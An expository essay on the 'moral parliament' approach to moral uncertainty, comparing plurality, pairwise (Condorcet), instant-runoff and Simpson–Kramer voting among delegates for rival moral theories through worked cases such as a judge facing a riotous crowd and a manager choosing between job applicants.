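# Majority voting and ranked voting among delegates for rival moral theories

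## Moral theories as voters

A moral parliament is a way of deciding what to do when one does not know which moral theory is correct. The decision-maker imagines an assembly in which every theory she finds at all plausible has delegates, with more delegates for the theories she finds more plausible. She then does whatever the assembly votes for. Philosophers devised the idea for individual people, and computer scientists have since adapted it for machines that face moral choices. The same delegates, holding the same opinions, can choose different acts under different voting rules.

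Treating moral theories as voters is a response to a common problem, moral uncertainty. This is doubt about what one ought to do that would remain even if one knew every relevant fact about the world. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant or buy four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if Alice knows all this, she may not know whether she has a duty to give the money away, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

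Such doubt comes in degrees. Alice's credence in a theory is her degree of belief that it is correct, a number from 0 to 1, and her credences in all the rival theories add up to 1. MacAskill and colleagues do not assume that real people have exact credences, and they hold that their argument does not depend on the exact values. That seems right for general claims about voting rules, but in a particular count a single percentage point can separate first place from second.

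They define the choiceworthiness of an option as the strength of the reasons a theory gives for choosing it. They call an option appropriate if a rational and morally conscientious person with the decision-maker's beliefs and options would prefer no other. An appropriate act can therefore be wrong. Alice may weigh her credences faultlessly and go to the restaurant, yet still do wrong if a theory she thought unlikely is true and forbids going.

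### Bostrom's parliament

Some earlier writers thought little could be done about this. Edward Gracely, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, held that one should work out which theory is most likely to be right and follow it, since weighing the demands of rival theories against each other is meaningless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, suggested an alternative in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (2009). Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the probability one assigns it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and one should act as the parliament decides. Bostrom called the idea a kind of metaphor, "a bit under-determined" and probably not literally correct.

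His illustration gives 10% credence to total utilitarianism, which holds that the best act produces the most total happiness, and 90% to moral egoism, which holds that one should look after oneself. A person with these credences would live mostly selfishly but might give some of her income to research on risks to human survival, which the utilitarian delegates consider especially important. The utilitarians gain this concession by bargaining. If the ninety egoists simply voted for their first choice on every question, the ten utilitarians would lose every vote they contested.

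Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, gave the proposal its first formal treatment and traced it back to a suggestion Bostrom made in 2006. In their simplest version, a theory gets one delegate for each percentage point of credence, which makes a parliament of 100. A larger parliament can represent fractions of a percent, so a theory with 12.5% credence would get 125 delegates out of 1,000. The delegates also need a voting rule, whatever the size of the parliament. Newberry and Ord list several methods used in real elections, note that voting theorists have reached no consensus on which is best, and conclude that the moral parliament is a family of possible solutions. Someone who wants to use it as a procedure must first choose a rule.

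### From elections to theories

Voting rules have a large literature in social choice theory, which studies how a group can get from its members' preferences to a collective decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century. MacAskill and colleagues argue that deciding under moral uncertainty has the same formal structure, with theories in the place of people.

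| Social choice | Moral uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Moral theories |
| An individual's preferences or utilities | A theory's choiceworthiness ordering or amounts |
| A voting rule, or another rule for combining preferences | A procedure for deciding under moral uncertainty |
| Adding up everyone's utility | Maximising expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted average of the amounts |

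They prefer the procedure in the last row wherever it is available. It needs theories that supply amounts on a common scale, which rival theories may not share. The main attraction of the voting analogy is that rules that work from rankings need neither amounts nor a common scale, so they can be used despite Gracely's difficulty. Voting theorists have also proved many results about which rules have which properties, and these results may carry over from electorates to credences.

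How far voting theory carries over to moral theories depends on how good the analogy is, and MacAskill and colleagues name two places where it fails. One is that voters in an ordinary election count equally, whereas someone can find utilitarianism far more credible than egoism. This is easily fixed by weighting each theory's ranking by the credence in it. Giving each theory delegates in proportion to its credence has the same effect, since 35 delegates who fill in identical ballots count for as much as one voter with a weight of 35. The resulting electorate is unusual in that its hundred members cast only as many different ballots as there are theories.

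The other, deeper failure arises because theories differ in how much information they supply. An ordinal theory only ranks options from most to least choiceworthy. One can attach numbers to the ranking, but 3, 2, 1 serves exactly as well as 100, 2, 1 because only the order matters. A cardinal theory gives amounts of choiceworthiness. On the most common kind of cardinal scale, the interval scale, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps between options are meaningful.

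A theory's treatment of gambles can show whether it has such gaps. If a form of utilitarianism holds that saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving two others and a 50% chance of saving nobody, then saving one must lie halfway in value between saving nobody and saving two, so the two gaps are equal. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics does not allow this comparison. Murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they think it makes no sense, even roughly, to ask which gap is larger. The test requires a gamble between the best and worst acts that is exactly as choiceworthy as the middle one, and on Kant's view there may be no such gamble.

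Social choice theorists generally assume that all voters supply the same kind of information, but a person in moral doubt cannot assume this about moral theories. She may have some credence in both Kant and utilitarianism, and Tarsney points out in *Vive la Différence?* that some theories may only sort acts into permissible and impermissible. In Newberry and Ord's example, a diner called Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 20% credence to a view that forbids pork and makes no distinction between the other two dishes, so delegates for that view cannot produce a full ranking without inventing part of it.

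One response, which Tarsney calls structural depletion, is to discard information until every theory has the same simple structure. He finds notable drawbacks in this and in the two alternatives he examines. Any rule that uses only rankings requires some structural depletion whenever one of the theories is cardinal.

MacAskill and colleagues mention two further differences between moral theories and voters. First, a person's credences shift as she hears new arguments, so a rule for moral uncertainty must handle an electorate that keeps changing in size, which they say voting systems rarely have to do. Second, the decision-maker fills in all the ballots herself and knows how each theory ranks the options, so insincere voting, a concern in real elections, need not arise unless she imagines, as Bostrom does, delegates who bargain.

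### One mind or many people

Delegates represent a single agent's moral uncertainty in the work of Bostrom and of MacAskill and colleagues, but they represent people in other work. A reply to a confused user, posted under the announcement of an online moral parliament tool by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, explains both readings. The parliament can be a group of people in an organisation who must allocate resources together, or it can be one individual, in which case more delegates for a worldview means a higher credence in it.

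Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) give a clear example of voting by people in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used data from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about dilemmas for self-driving cars, to learn a model of the visitors' preferences. Their system then combined those preferences whenever it faced a new dilemma. Even if every visitor were sure of her own view, there would still be a disagreement to settle.

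Training language models raises the same issue less visibly. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers turn the comparisons into a single score that guides the model's training. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe that this method treats conflicting judgments as noisy measurements of one shared truth. They argue that when the judges really disagree about what is desirable, fitting the score aggregates their preferences by a rule hidden in the training objective.

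Several proposals for morally uncertain machines mix the two readings. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) defines credence as the degree of belief that an agent or its designer has in a theory, but lets the designer set it by surveying stakeholders. The model in *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (2021) sorts a society's moral differences into a few classes with distinct preferences and uses those classes to express an AI system's uncertainty. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) treats a credence as a proxy for the proportion of people who favour a theory, so an evenly divided population gives each side 0.5, but a footnote adds that a credence may also express one individual's confidence.

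The arithmetic is the same whether the voters are people or moral theories, which is no doubt why the two cases get confused, but the reasons for caring about the result are different. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, treats the single-person problem as one of rational decision-making, not of ethics or political philosophy as such. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, similarly distinguish what an individual should do when unsure about morality from when a government may enforce a law on people who reasonably disagree. A voting rule that ignores a minority may wrong the people in it, whereas if Alice ignores a theory in which she has 10% credence, she wrongs no voter, and the objection must be that she has reasoned badly.

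If 35% of a country's citizens are utilitarians, it does not follow that a machine, or anyone else, should be 35% confident in utilitarianism. That inference needs the further premise that the number of a theory's adherents is good evidence of its truth. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes between seeking a compromise among the parties to a moral disagreement and treating their disagreement as evidence about what is right.

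Szabo and Modgil describe a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, that can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. Its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but depends on a hurried forecast of how long the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil cut the weight of utilitarianism in judging that option to a tenth, and they say that deontology, the family of theories built on duties and prohibitions, should prevail here even if most people prefer utilitarianism. This looks sensible for a single reasoner, since nobody should rely heavily on a method that is working badly. But if the weights are people's votes, the robot has discounted the votes of a majority, and its designers owe those people an explanation.

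### The judge's case

MacAskill and colleagues compare voting rules on a case that is small enough to work through by hand. Julia is a judge about to give her verdict on Smith, who stands accused of murder. She is very confident that he is innocent. Outside the court a crowd is desperate to see him convicted, and Julia has three options:

- A: convict Smith.
- B: call a retrial.
- C: acquit him.

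If Julia acquits Smith, the crowd will riot and several people will die. If she convicts him, the crowd will go home and an innocent man will be punished. A retrial would prevent a riot today and end in Smith's acquittal at a later date, when a riot would be much less likely. Julia has no important doubt about any of this, but she is unsure how to weigh the lives at risk in the street against the wrong of condemning a man she believes innocent, and she divides her credence between three theories.

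| Theory | Credence | Delegates out of 100 | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 35% | 35 | A, B, C |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | 34 | B, C, A |
| Deontology | 31% | 31 | C, B, A |

Voting theorists call such a list of rankings, together with their weights, a profile. MacAskill and colleagues do not give the reasons for each ranking, but they are easy to supply. For a utilitarian, several deaths in a riot are worse than one wrongful conviction, and a retrial at least lowers the risk of a riot. On the common-sense view, a retrial is best because it condemns nobody today and probably leads to no deaths, but an acquittal followed by a riot is still better than convicting an innocent man. A deontologist holds that a judge must not punish someone she believes innocent, whatever the crowd may do, and that she should not delay declaring him innocent either.

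The case treats all three theories as merely ordinal. This is artificial for utilitarianism, because a utilitarian could normally estimate how much worse several deaths are than one wrongful conviction, and the ranking A, B, C omits that estimate.

The delegates represent Julia's own doubts about which of three moral theories is right. Each theory ranks a different option first, and none has half of the delegates. Julia considers the crowd's opinion of Smith only to predict what the crowd will do. If the percentages had come from a poll of the town, the people shouting outside the court would be among the voters.

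## Counting first choices

The quickest way for Julia's parliament to reach a verdict is to count each delegate's first choice. Conviction gets 35 votes, a retrial 34 and acquittal 31. Julia therefore convicts a man she is very confident is innocent, although the other 65 delegates rank conviction last of the three options.

People sometimes call this a decision by simple majority. The phrase is best avoided because it can mean plurality, absolute majority or pairwise majority, which can give different results.

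Under plurality voting, each delegate names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord count it among the most common methods in real parliaments and elections. In a parliament of 100 delegates, an option can win with as few as 34 votes when there are three options, and as few as 11 when there are ten.

An absolute majority is more than half of all the delegates, so at least 51 out of 100. None of Julia's options has one. If she required one, she would have no verdict and would need a further rule, since she has to choose one of the three options.

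An option has a pairwise majority over another when most delegates rank it higher, regardless of where they rank the remaining options. Sixty-five delegates rank a retrial above conviction, so a retrial has a pairwise majority over conviction even though more delegates put conviction first.

### When there are only two options

With two options, these distinctions make no difference, provided every theory prefers one option to the other. If the theories that prefer option X have total credence p, those that prefer option Y have the remaining 1 − p, and X gets a share p of the first choices. X wins a plurality vote, has an absolute majority and wins the pairwise comparison exactly when p is more than a half, because all three counts use the same votes.

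The Borda rule, which adds up ranks, gives the same answer. In the version MacAskill and colleagues use, an option's score from a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number ranked above it. X therefore gains p from the theories that prefer it and loses 1 − p from the others, so X scores 2p − 1 and Y scores 1 − 2p. X scores higher when p is more than a half, and every count is a tie when p is exactly a half.

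The proviso about strict preferences matters because the voting rules can disagree when some delegates are indifferent. Suppose 40 delegates prefer X, 30 prefer Y and 30 are indifferent. If the indifferent delegates abstain, X wins on plurality, pairwise comparison and Borda scores, but lacks an absolute majority. If they have to vote and all name Y, then Y wins the plurality count by 60 to 40, while X still wins the pairwise comparison.

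When delegates rank options strictly, plurality, pairwise majority and Borda can disagree only if there are at least three options. Someone who can honestly reduce her decision to two options does not have to choose between these rules. This is hard to do honestly, because there is nearly always a compromise or a delay, such as Julia's retrial, that could be added to the list.

### Favourite theories and favourite options

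In the philosophical literature on moral uncertainty, Gracely's advice to find the theory most likely to be right and follow it is now called My Favourite Theory. Under this rule, an option is appropriate if the theory in which the decision-maker has most credence permits it. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of the rule in 2014. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), Gustafsson remarks that many people deal with moral doubt this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly.

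Under a similar rule, My Favourite Option, one chooses the act that is most likely to be permissible. To find it, one adds up, for each act, one's credences in the theories that permit it. The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested this rule but ultimately rejected it.

The two can disagree even when there are only two options. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, which introduces some of the main components of the organisation's moral parliament tool, describes a village that can no longer feed its growing population and wants to turn the neighbouring forest into grazing land. The forest is the only suitable habitat of an endangered species of monkey. If the villagers raze it, the monkeys will starve, but if they don't, many people will go short of food, which will cause serious illness and possibly deaths. The decision-maker divides her credence as follows.

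| Theory | Credence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Species-neutral justice: every individual, human or not, is owed a minimum of welfare | 40% | Preserve |
| Species-neutral utilitarianism: maximise total welfare, whatever the species | 30% | Raze |
| Humans-only prioritarianism: human welfare matters far more, and that of the worst off counts extra | 30% | Raze |

My Favourite Theory requires preserving the forest, because justice has the highest credence. My Favourite Option requires razing it, because razing has a 60% chance of being permissible. The delegates would also vote to raze it, by 60 to 40. With two options, counting first choices, comparing in pairs and adding up ranks all give the same result.

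My Favourite Theory is easy to confuse with plurality voting, but it selects the theory with the most credence and follows that theory alone, whereas plurality voting adds up the credence behind each act. Newberry and Ord liken My Favourite Theory to a parliament in which the party with the most delegates has absolute power, and they call this a "tyranny of the plurality". The two methods select the same act when no two theories rank the same act first, as in Julia's case, or when one theory has more than half of the credence. In Gustafsson's example of a choice between two acts, one theory has slightly more than half of the credence and its rival has the rest. My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and the Borda rule all select the act that the more credible theory ranks first.

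My Favourite Option is the same as plurality voting when each theory permits exactly one option. When some theories permit several, it corresponds to approval voting, in which delegates back every option they find acceptable. Newberry and Ord draw this parallel and add that the delegates must not vote tactically or make deals. Kira's choice of dinner illustrates the difference. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare and favours the pork pie, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams and favours the linguine, 10% in one that counts all animals and favours the lentil curry, and 20% in the view that forbids pork. The 20 anti-pork delegates have no single first choice.

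| Dish | Plurality, if the 20 all name linguine | Plurality, if the 20 all name curry | Plurality, if the 20 divide evenly | My Favourite Option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Linguine with clams | 50 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Lentil curry | 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Plurality voting can select linguine, pork pie or a tie between them, depending on how twenty delegates handle a question on which their theory is neutral. My Favourite Option selects linguine, while My Favourite Theory selects pork pie, although Kira thinks choosing it is 60% likely to be wrong.

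### The case for counting this way

First-choice rules are easy to use. To apply My Favourite Theory, one needs to know only which theory one finds most credible and what it recommends. My Favourite Option requires only adding up the credences of the theories that recommend each option. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is harder because it requires measuring each option's choiceworthiness under every theory on a common scale. Newberry and Ord regard the simplicity of first-choice rules as a practical virtue, since a procedure that nobody can carry out is little help to someone who has to act.

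These rules also don't require comparing amounts of value across theories. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of killing one person to save fifty. A theory based on rights forbids it and utilitarianism requires it, but there is no intuitive answer as to under which theory more is at stake. Gustafsson argues that someone with credence in two theories does not seem committed to any particular exchange rate between their units of value. If one unit of average well-being trades for one unit of total well-being, average utilitarianism will count for almost nothing beside total utilitarianism in most choices, and he thinks any other rate would be arbitrary and even less plausible.

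This is a serious argument against adding up amounts, but it gives little reason to prefer plurality to pairwise majority voting or the Borda rule, which need no exchange rate either. Unlike those two, first-choice rules don't need a ranking of the options below the top. That is an advantage with theories that only sort acts into permissible and impermissible. Kira's anti-pork delegates, for example, can fill in an approval ballot without inventing a ranking.

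### What happens below first place

However, most theories also rank the remaining options, and a count of first choices ignores those rankings. This is MacAskill and colleagues' main objection to My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option when theories supply only rankings, and they support it with the judge's case. Both rules select conviction, as plurality voting does. Yet Julia, the judge, thinks a retrial is almost as likely to be the right choice, and she is certain that it is at least the second best. MacAskill and colleagues find it highly plausible that this certainty should outweigh a slightly lower chance of being best.

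A defender of My Favourite Option can reply that conviction minimises Julia's chance of acting wrongly. MacAskill and colleagues themselves generally call an option wrong if some other option is more choiceworthy, however close the two may be. By that definition, Julia has a 65% chance of acting wrongly if she convicts, 66% if she orders a retrial and 69% if she acquits. But conviction is only one percentage point better than a retrial on this measure, and it has a 65% chance of being the worst option available, while a retrial has no chance of being the worst. One can judge this a poor trade-off without knowing how much worse last place is than second. Conviction's lead is also fragile, because a retrial would win by 35 to 34 if Julia moved one percentage point of credence from utilitarianism to common-sense morality.

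In the forest example, Rethink Priorities mentions razing half the forest as a possible compromise. If all three theories ranked that option second, it would get no first-choice votes and would lose under plurality voting, however credence was divided among the theories. A compromise wins such a vote only if some delegates already like it best or if the delegates have bargained beforehand.

Under plurality voting, a bloc with more than half of the delegates decides everything. Newberry and Ord call this dictatorship by majority. A person with 51% credence in utilitarianism would act on every question exactly as she would if she were certain of it, and the other 49 delegates would have no influence. Rethink Priorities makes a similar objection to My Favourite Theory, which lets one theory decide everything even without a majority. The decision-maker behaves the same way whether she is sure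 of a theory or finds it only slightly more credible than each of its competitors. That looks like a defect if moral uncertainty ought to make some difference to conduct.

It is less clear how much weight this complaint deserves. In a single choice between two acts, with only rankings to go on, it is hard to see what Julia or anyone else should do except side with the 51%. The complaint is stronger over a lifetime of decisions, because a theory nearly as credible as its rival never prevails when the two disagree. It applies to pairwise methods as well as plurality, since a bloc of more than half wins every pairwise comparison, though the Borda rule can sometimes overrule such a bloc.

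### How many theories are there?

My Favourite Theory has a further problem that plurality voting among delegates does not share. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, describe Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so My Favourite Theory requires the killing. She then learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of utilitarianism, both of which require the killing, and divides her 60% equally between them. The theory that forbids the killing is now her favourite, at 40% against 30% and 30%, so My Favourite Theory now forbids it.

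Newberry and Ord push the numbers further. Someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in egoism. Each variant has 9%, so egoism is the favourite theory, and she may have to do something she is 90% sure is wrong when she could do something she is 90% sure is right. Since nearly any theory can be subdivided again, they conclude that the rule simply does not function without an account of what makes two theories distinct. Delegates who vote on options need no such account, because if the utilitarian variants agree about the act, 90 delegates vote for it whether they sit as one party or as ten. (If the variants favour slightly different acts their votes may scatter, but that is a problem about how one divides up options.)

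Gustafsson and Torpman were aware of these difficulties, and their version of the rule is more elaborate than Gracely's. MacAskill and colleagues, whose criticisms prompted the revisions, describe it in detail. One addition deals with ties. Suppose John is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical anti-abortion view. If he may follow either whenever he likes, he can sabotage a clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore bar him from acting on whichever of the tied theories he has violated more recently, so in effect he has to keep following the one he acted on first.

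Another addition covers cases where the favourite theory is indifferent between the options. MacAskill and Ord imagine Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. Her favourite theory gives no weight to animals and permits both, while another theory she finds plausible condemns the foie gras. It would be odd to treat the two dishes as equally appropriate when only the foie gras might be wrong. Under the revised rule, she consults her second-favourite theory whenever the first permits every option, then her third, and so on. My Favourite Option gets this case right without revision, because the risotto is certain to be permissible.

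Gustafsson and Torpman address the problem of counting theories by treating two theories as versions of the same theory if, and only if, the agent is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different acts. Merely verbal distinctions then don't affect the count, and Sophie's two utilitarianisms count as one if she is sure that they will never diverge in practice.

MacAskill and Ord answer that, with such a demanding test, any real person would have only a tiny credence in her favourite theory. Their example is Tracy, who must choose between a larger total benefit shared unequally and a slightly smaller one shared equally. She is almost certain that prioritarianism is correct but unsure how much extra weight to give the worse off. She has 1% credence in each of 98 variants of prioritarianism, which disagree only in rare cases, and 2% in utilitarianism. All 98 variants favour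 the equal distribution. Gustafsson and Torpman's rule requires Tracy to choose the unequal one, which she is 98% sure is wrong.

Gustafsson thinks the example fails on either of two readings of the objection. If the objection is that Tracy should not do what is very probably wrong, it relies on My Favourite Option or a weaker version of it, and those rules can make a person's choices cycle over a series of decisions. If the objection is that the 98 variants belong together, there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. He adds that it may be right for a theory with an arbitrary element, such as the precise weighting in prioritarianism, to do badly in the count.

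MacAskill and colleagues deny that they rely on any general ban on almost certain wrongdoing. They could hardly accept one, since maximising expected choiceworthiness sometimes favours an act that every theory considers slightly wrong. The other half of the dilemma is fair but incomplete, because it doesn't say how to group the theories. Tarsney has suggested, and Gustafsson has adopted, grouping theories whose amounts can be compared with each other and following the most credible group. MacAskill and colleagues respond that if none of Tracy's theories are comparable, utilitarianism still wins with 2%. But incomparability is a strong assumption about 98 theories that differ only in the shape of one curve. Even so, the suggestion has a drawback for anyone drawn to My Favourite Theory by its simplicity, because comparisons of amounts, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary, now determine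 what counts as a theory.

Gustafsson has since rejected My Favourite Theory, though not because of Tracy. He found that over a series of choices the rule can require a plan that is worse in expectation according to every theory in which one has any credence. He found the same fault in My Favourite Option and the Borda rule.

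## Comparing options in pairs

Plurality ballots don't record that 65 of Julia's delegates prefer a retrial to a conviction. Pairwise rules start from majorities like this, one for each pair of options. Julia's three options make three pairs.

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrial or conviction | 65 | 35 | Retrial |
| Retrial or acquittal | 69 | 31 | Retrial |
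| Acquittal or conviction | 65 | 35 | Acquittal |

The retrial beats both rivals. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other option one-on-one a Condorcet winner. There can be at most one, because two would have to beat each other. Condorcet argued in 1785 that such an option is the best choice (Brandt, Dong and Peters 2024, *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*). Conviction, which won the plurality count, loses both its comparisons. Borda had noticed by 1784 that plurality voting can select an option that loses to every other (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Voting Methods*).

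MacAskill and colleagues restate the test in terms of credence. One option beats another if the decision-maker thinks it is more likely to be the more choiceworthy option than the less choiceworthy one. Julia thinks a retrial is 65% likely to be better than convicting Smith and 69% likely to be better than acquitting him, so a retrial beats both.

The retrial's position is much more secure than conviction's one-vote lead in the plurality count. No theory ranks the retrial last, so a delegate who prefers conviction to a retrial must rank conviction first, and the same goes for acquittal. Neither can beat the retrial without an absolute majority of first choices. The retrial would therefore remain the Condorcet winner however Julia redistributed her credence, as long as utilitarianism and deontology each stayed below 50%. With three options, the same holds for any compromise that no theory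 ranks last. But a compromise loses if most delegates rank another option first. In the forest example, razing half the forest would lose to razing all of it by 60 to 40.

### Instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting also uses the lower rankings, but in stages. If no option has more than half of the first choices, the rule eliminates the option with the fewest. Each of that option's votes then goes to the next remaining option on the delegate's ballot. This continues until some option has a majority. Instant-runoff voting is also called ranked-choice voting, the alternative vote and the Hare rule.

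Julia's parliament begins with 35 votes for conviction, 34 for a retrial and 31 for acquittal. The rule eliminates acquittal, the deontological delegates switch their votes to a retrial, and the retrial wins by 65 to 35.

Instant-runoff narrowly selects the Condorcet winner here. If Julia moved two percentage points of credence from common-sense morality to deontology, the first count would be 35 for conviction, 32 for a retrial and 33 for acquittal. The rule would eliminate the retrial, the common-sense delegates' votes would go to acquittal, and Julia would acquit Smith by 65 to 35. Yet a retrial would still beat acquittal by 67 to 33 in a direct vote.

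An option with broad support can still be eliminated in the early rounds if too few delegates rank it first. Rethink Priorities gives an extreme case in which the delegates divide their first choices among seven options, A to G, and all rank an eighth option, H, second. H is eliminated immediately, although it intuitively has more support than any of the others. Suppose that 22 of 100 delegates rank A first and 13 rank each of the other six first. In head-to-head votes, H would beat A by 78 to 22 and each of the other six by 87 to 13.

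A stranger fault is that an option can lose because it has gained support. A rule is monotonic if moving an option up in some delegates' rankings, with everything else unchanged, can never turn it from a winner into a loser. Plurality voting is monotonic, but instant-runoff isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the failure in a two-round runoff, which works the same way as instant-runoff when there are three options. Its example has 17 voters, who could equally be delegates.

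| Ranking, best first | Delegates before | Delegates after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 |

Before the change, A and B have six first choices each and C has five. The rule strikes out C, whose delegates move to A, and A beats B by 11 to 6. Two of B's delegates then raise A from second place to first. A now has eight first choices, C has five and B has four, so the rule strikes out B instead. B's remaining delegates prefer C to A, and C wins by 9 to 8. A loses because its extra support came from B's delegates, which eliminated the opponent A could beat in the last round.

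In an election, two people would have to change their minds about A and B for this to happen. In a moral parliament, the decision-maker only has to move some credence from a theory that ranks the options B, A, C to one that ranks them A, B, C. Becoming more confident in a theory that favours A then causes her to stop choosing A. MacAskill and colleagues exclude instant-runoff for this reason, agreeing with voting theorists who consider the flaw devastating.

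In the rule's defence, *Split Cycle* (2020), which introduces a newer pairwise method of that name, points out that instant-runoff has two attractive properties. Its authors believe no other proposed method outside the Condorcet family combines them. One concerns clones, options so alike that every theory ranks them next to each other. The other is positive involvement, which means that a winning option still wins when another voter who ranks it first joins. Instant-runoff passes because the new vote adds to the winner's total and leaves every other total as it was, so the rule strikes out the same rivals in the same order.

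This limits the damage for someone who is morally uncertain. If a good argument leads her to raise her credence in a theory that ranks the current winner first, and she reduces her credence in all the others in proportion, the winner stays the same. The failure in the table occurs only if she takes the credence from one particular rival.

However, gaining delegates can still give a theory a worse result among its lower choices. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, one group of voters ranks the options A, B, C, while three other voters rank them B, C, A, one ranks them C, A, B, and three rank them C, B, A. If the first group has two members, the rule strikes out A, and B wins by 5 to 4. If it has four, the rule strikes out B, and C wins by 7 to 4. In a moral parliament, raising a theory's share of the delegates from 22% to 36% can therefore replace its second choice with its last. That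 looks worse than the first example, because it is common to learn something in favour of a theory, and doing so ought not to make the result worse by that theory's standards.

### Cycles

Pairwise voting has its own difficulty, because there may be no Condorcet winner. Newberry and Ord illustrate this with three theories that each have a third of the credence.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
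|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1/3 | A, B, C |
| T2 | 1/3 | B, C, A |
| T3 | 1/3 | C, A, B |

T1 and T3 rank A above B, T1 and T2 rank B above C, and T2 and T3 rank C above A. The result is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two thirds to one third. Each theory is consistent, but the majority's verdicts don't form a ranking. Cycles of this sort cannot arise in Julia's case because she has an option that no theory ranks last, whereas here each option comes last in some theory's ranking.

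An agent that looks at all three options together can treat the even cycle as a tie and pick any of them. An agent that compares two options and then sets the winner against the third has a worse problem, because the third option always wins and whoever sets the order of the comparisons determines the result. If the agent starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C and A, C wins and then loses to B.

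The agent can also end up paying to return to the option it started with. Suppose it has A, and someone offers to exchange A for C for a small fee, too small to affect how any theory ranks the options. Two thirds of the delegates accept. Two thirds then accept an exchange of C for B for the same fee, and two thirds accept B for A. The agent now has A again but has paid three fees, which is worse according to all three theories than keeping A and paying nothing. This can only happen if the delegates vote on each offer without considering what may come next, as they do in a parliament that meets separately for every choice.

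Newberry and Ord describe a similar loss that can occur even if the same options never return. When the parliament takes decisions separately, a theory's power depends only on its credence, and its delegates cannot concede a matter they consider minor in return for winning a later one they consider grave. For example, three theories might vote on three proposals in a row. Each proposal is a gain of one unit for two of the theories and a loss of ten for the third, each by its own measure, and a different theory loses each time. All three proposals pass by two thirds to one third. Each theory has then gained two units and lost ten, so every theory would have preferred to reject all three.

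Newberry and Ord consider bundling decisions together to reduce intransitivity, the failure of pairwise verdicts to form a consistent ranking. The more choices the parliament settles in one vote, the smaller the problem becomes, and it disappears if a single vote covers everything the agent will ever do. But nobody could work out the result of such a vote. Newberry and Ord call intransitivity a major theoretical defect, but they regard some of it as almost unavoidable if the parliament is to keep one of its attractions. A theory gets no extra votes when more is at stake according to that theory, so one with tiny credence cannot take over just because it ranks every choice as enormously important.

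Giving up pairwise votes would not be enough to avoid losses over a series of choices, since Gustafsson found a similar fault in the first-choice rules and the Borda rule. But cycles are a particular problem for pairwise voting because they can leave it without an answer even to a single choice, in which case it needs a further rule.

### Choosing a winner from a cycle

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate such a rule with the case of Jason, a manager at a large sales company who must choose between three job applicants. Applicant A is a single mother with no other chance of work. Applicant B is a recent graduate from a privileged background with a strong CV. Applicant C is a young black man from a poor background who has other work options. B is the best qualified, followed by C and then A, but Jason isn't sure that qualifications are all that matters morally.

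| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory: hiring the single mother is compassionate, and hiring simply on the basis of positive discrimination is disrespectful | 30% | A, B, C |
| Non-consequentialism: choose by qualifications for the job | 30% | B, C, A |
| Consequentialism: choose whoever will bring the most benefit to society | 40% | C, A, B |

The three rankings are the same as in Newberry and Ord's example, but the credences are no longer equal. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. These majorities still form a cycle, so no applicant is a Condorcet winner.

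The Simpson–Kramer method selects the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. The size of a defeat is the total credence in theories that favor the winning option minus the total credence in theories that favor the losing one.

| Applicant | Wins | Loses | Size of worst defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Against B, 70 to 30 | Against C, 30 to 70 | 40 points |
| B | Against C, 60 to 40 | Against A, 30 to 70 | 40 points |
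| C | Against A, 70 to 30 | Against B, 40 to 60 | 20 points |

Jason should therefore hire C. MacAskill and colleagues think that C is intuitively the right answer. Each theory's ranking is a rotation of the others, so each applicant comes first once, second once and last once. Given this symmetry, they argue, the ranking with the most credence should prevail. The method also always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, because a Condorcet winner has no defeats.

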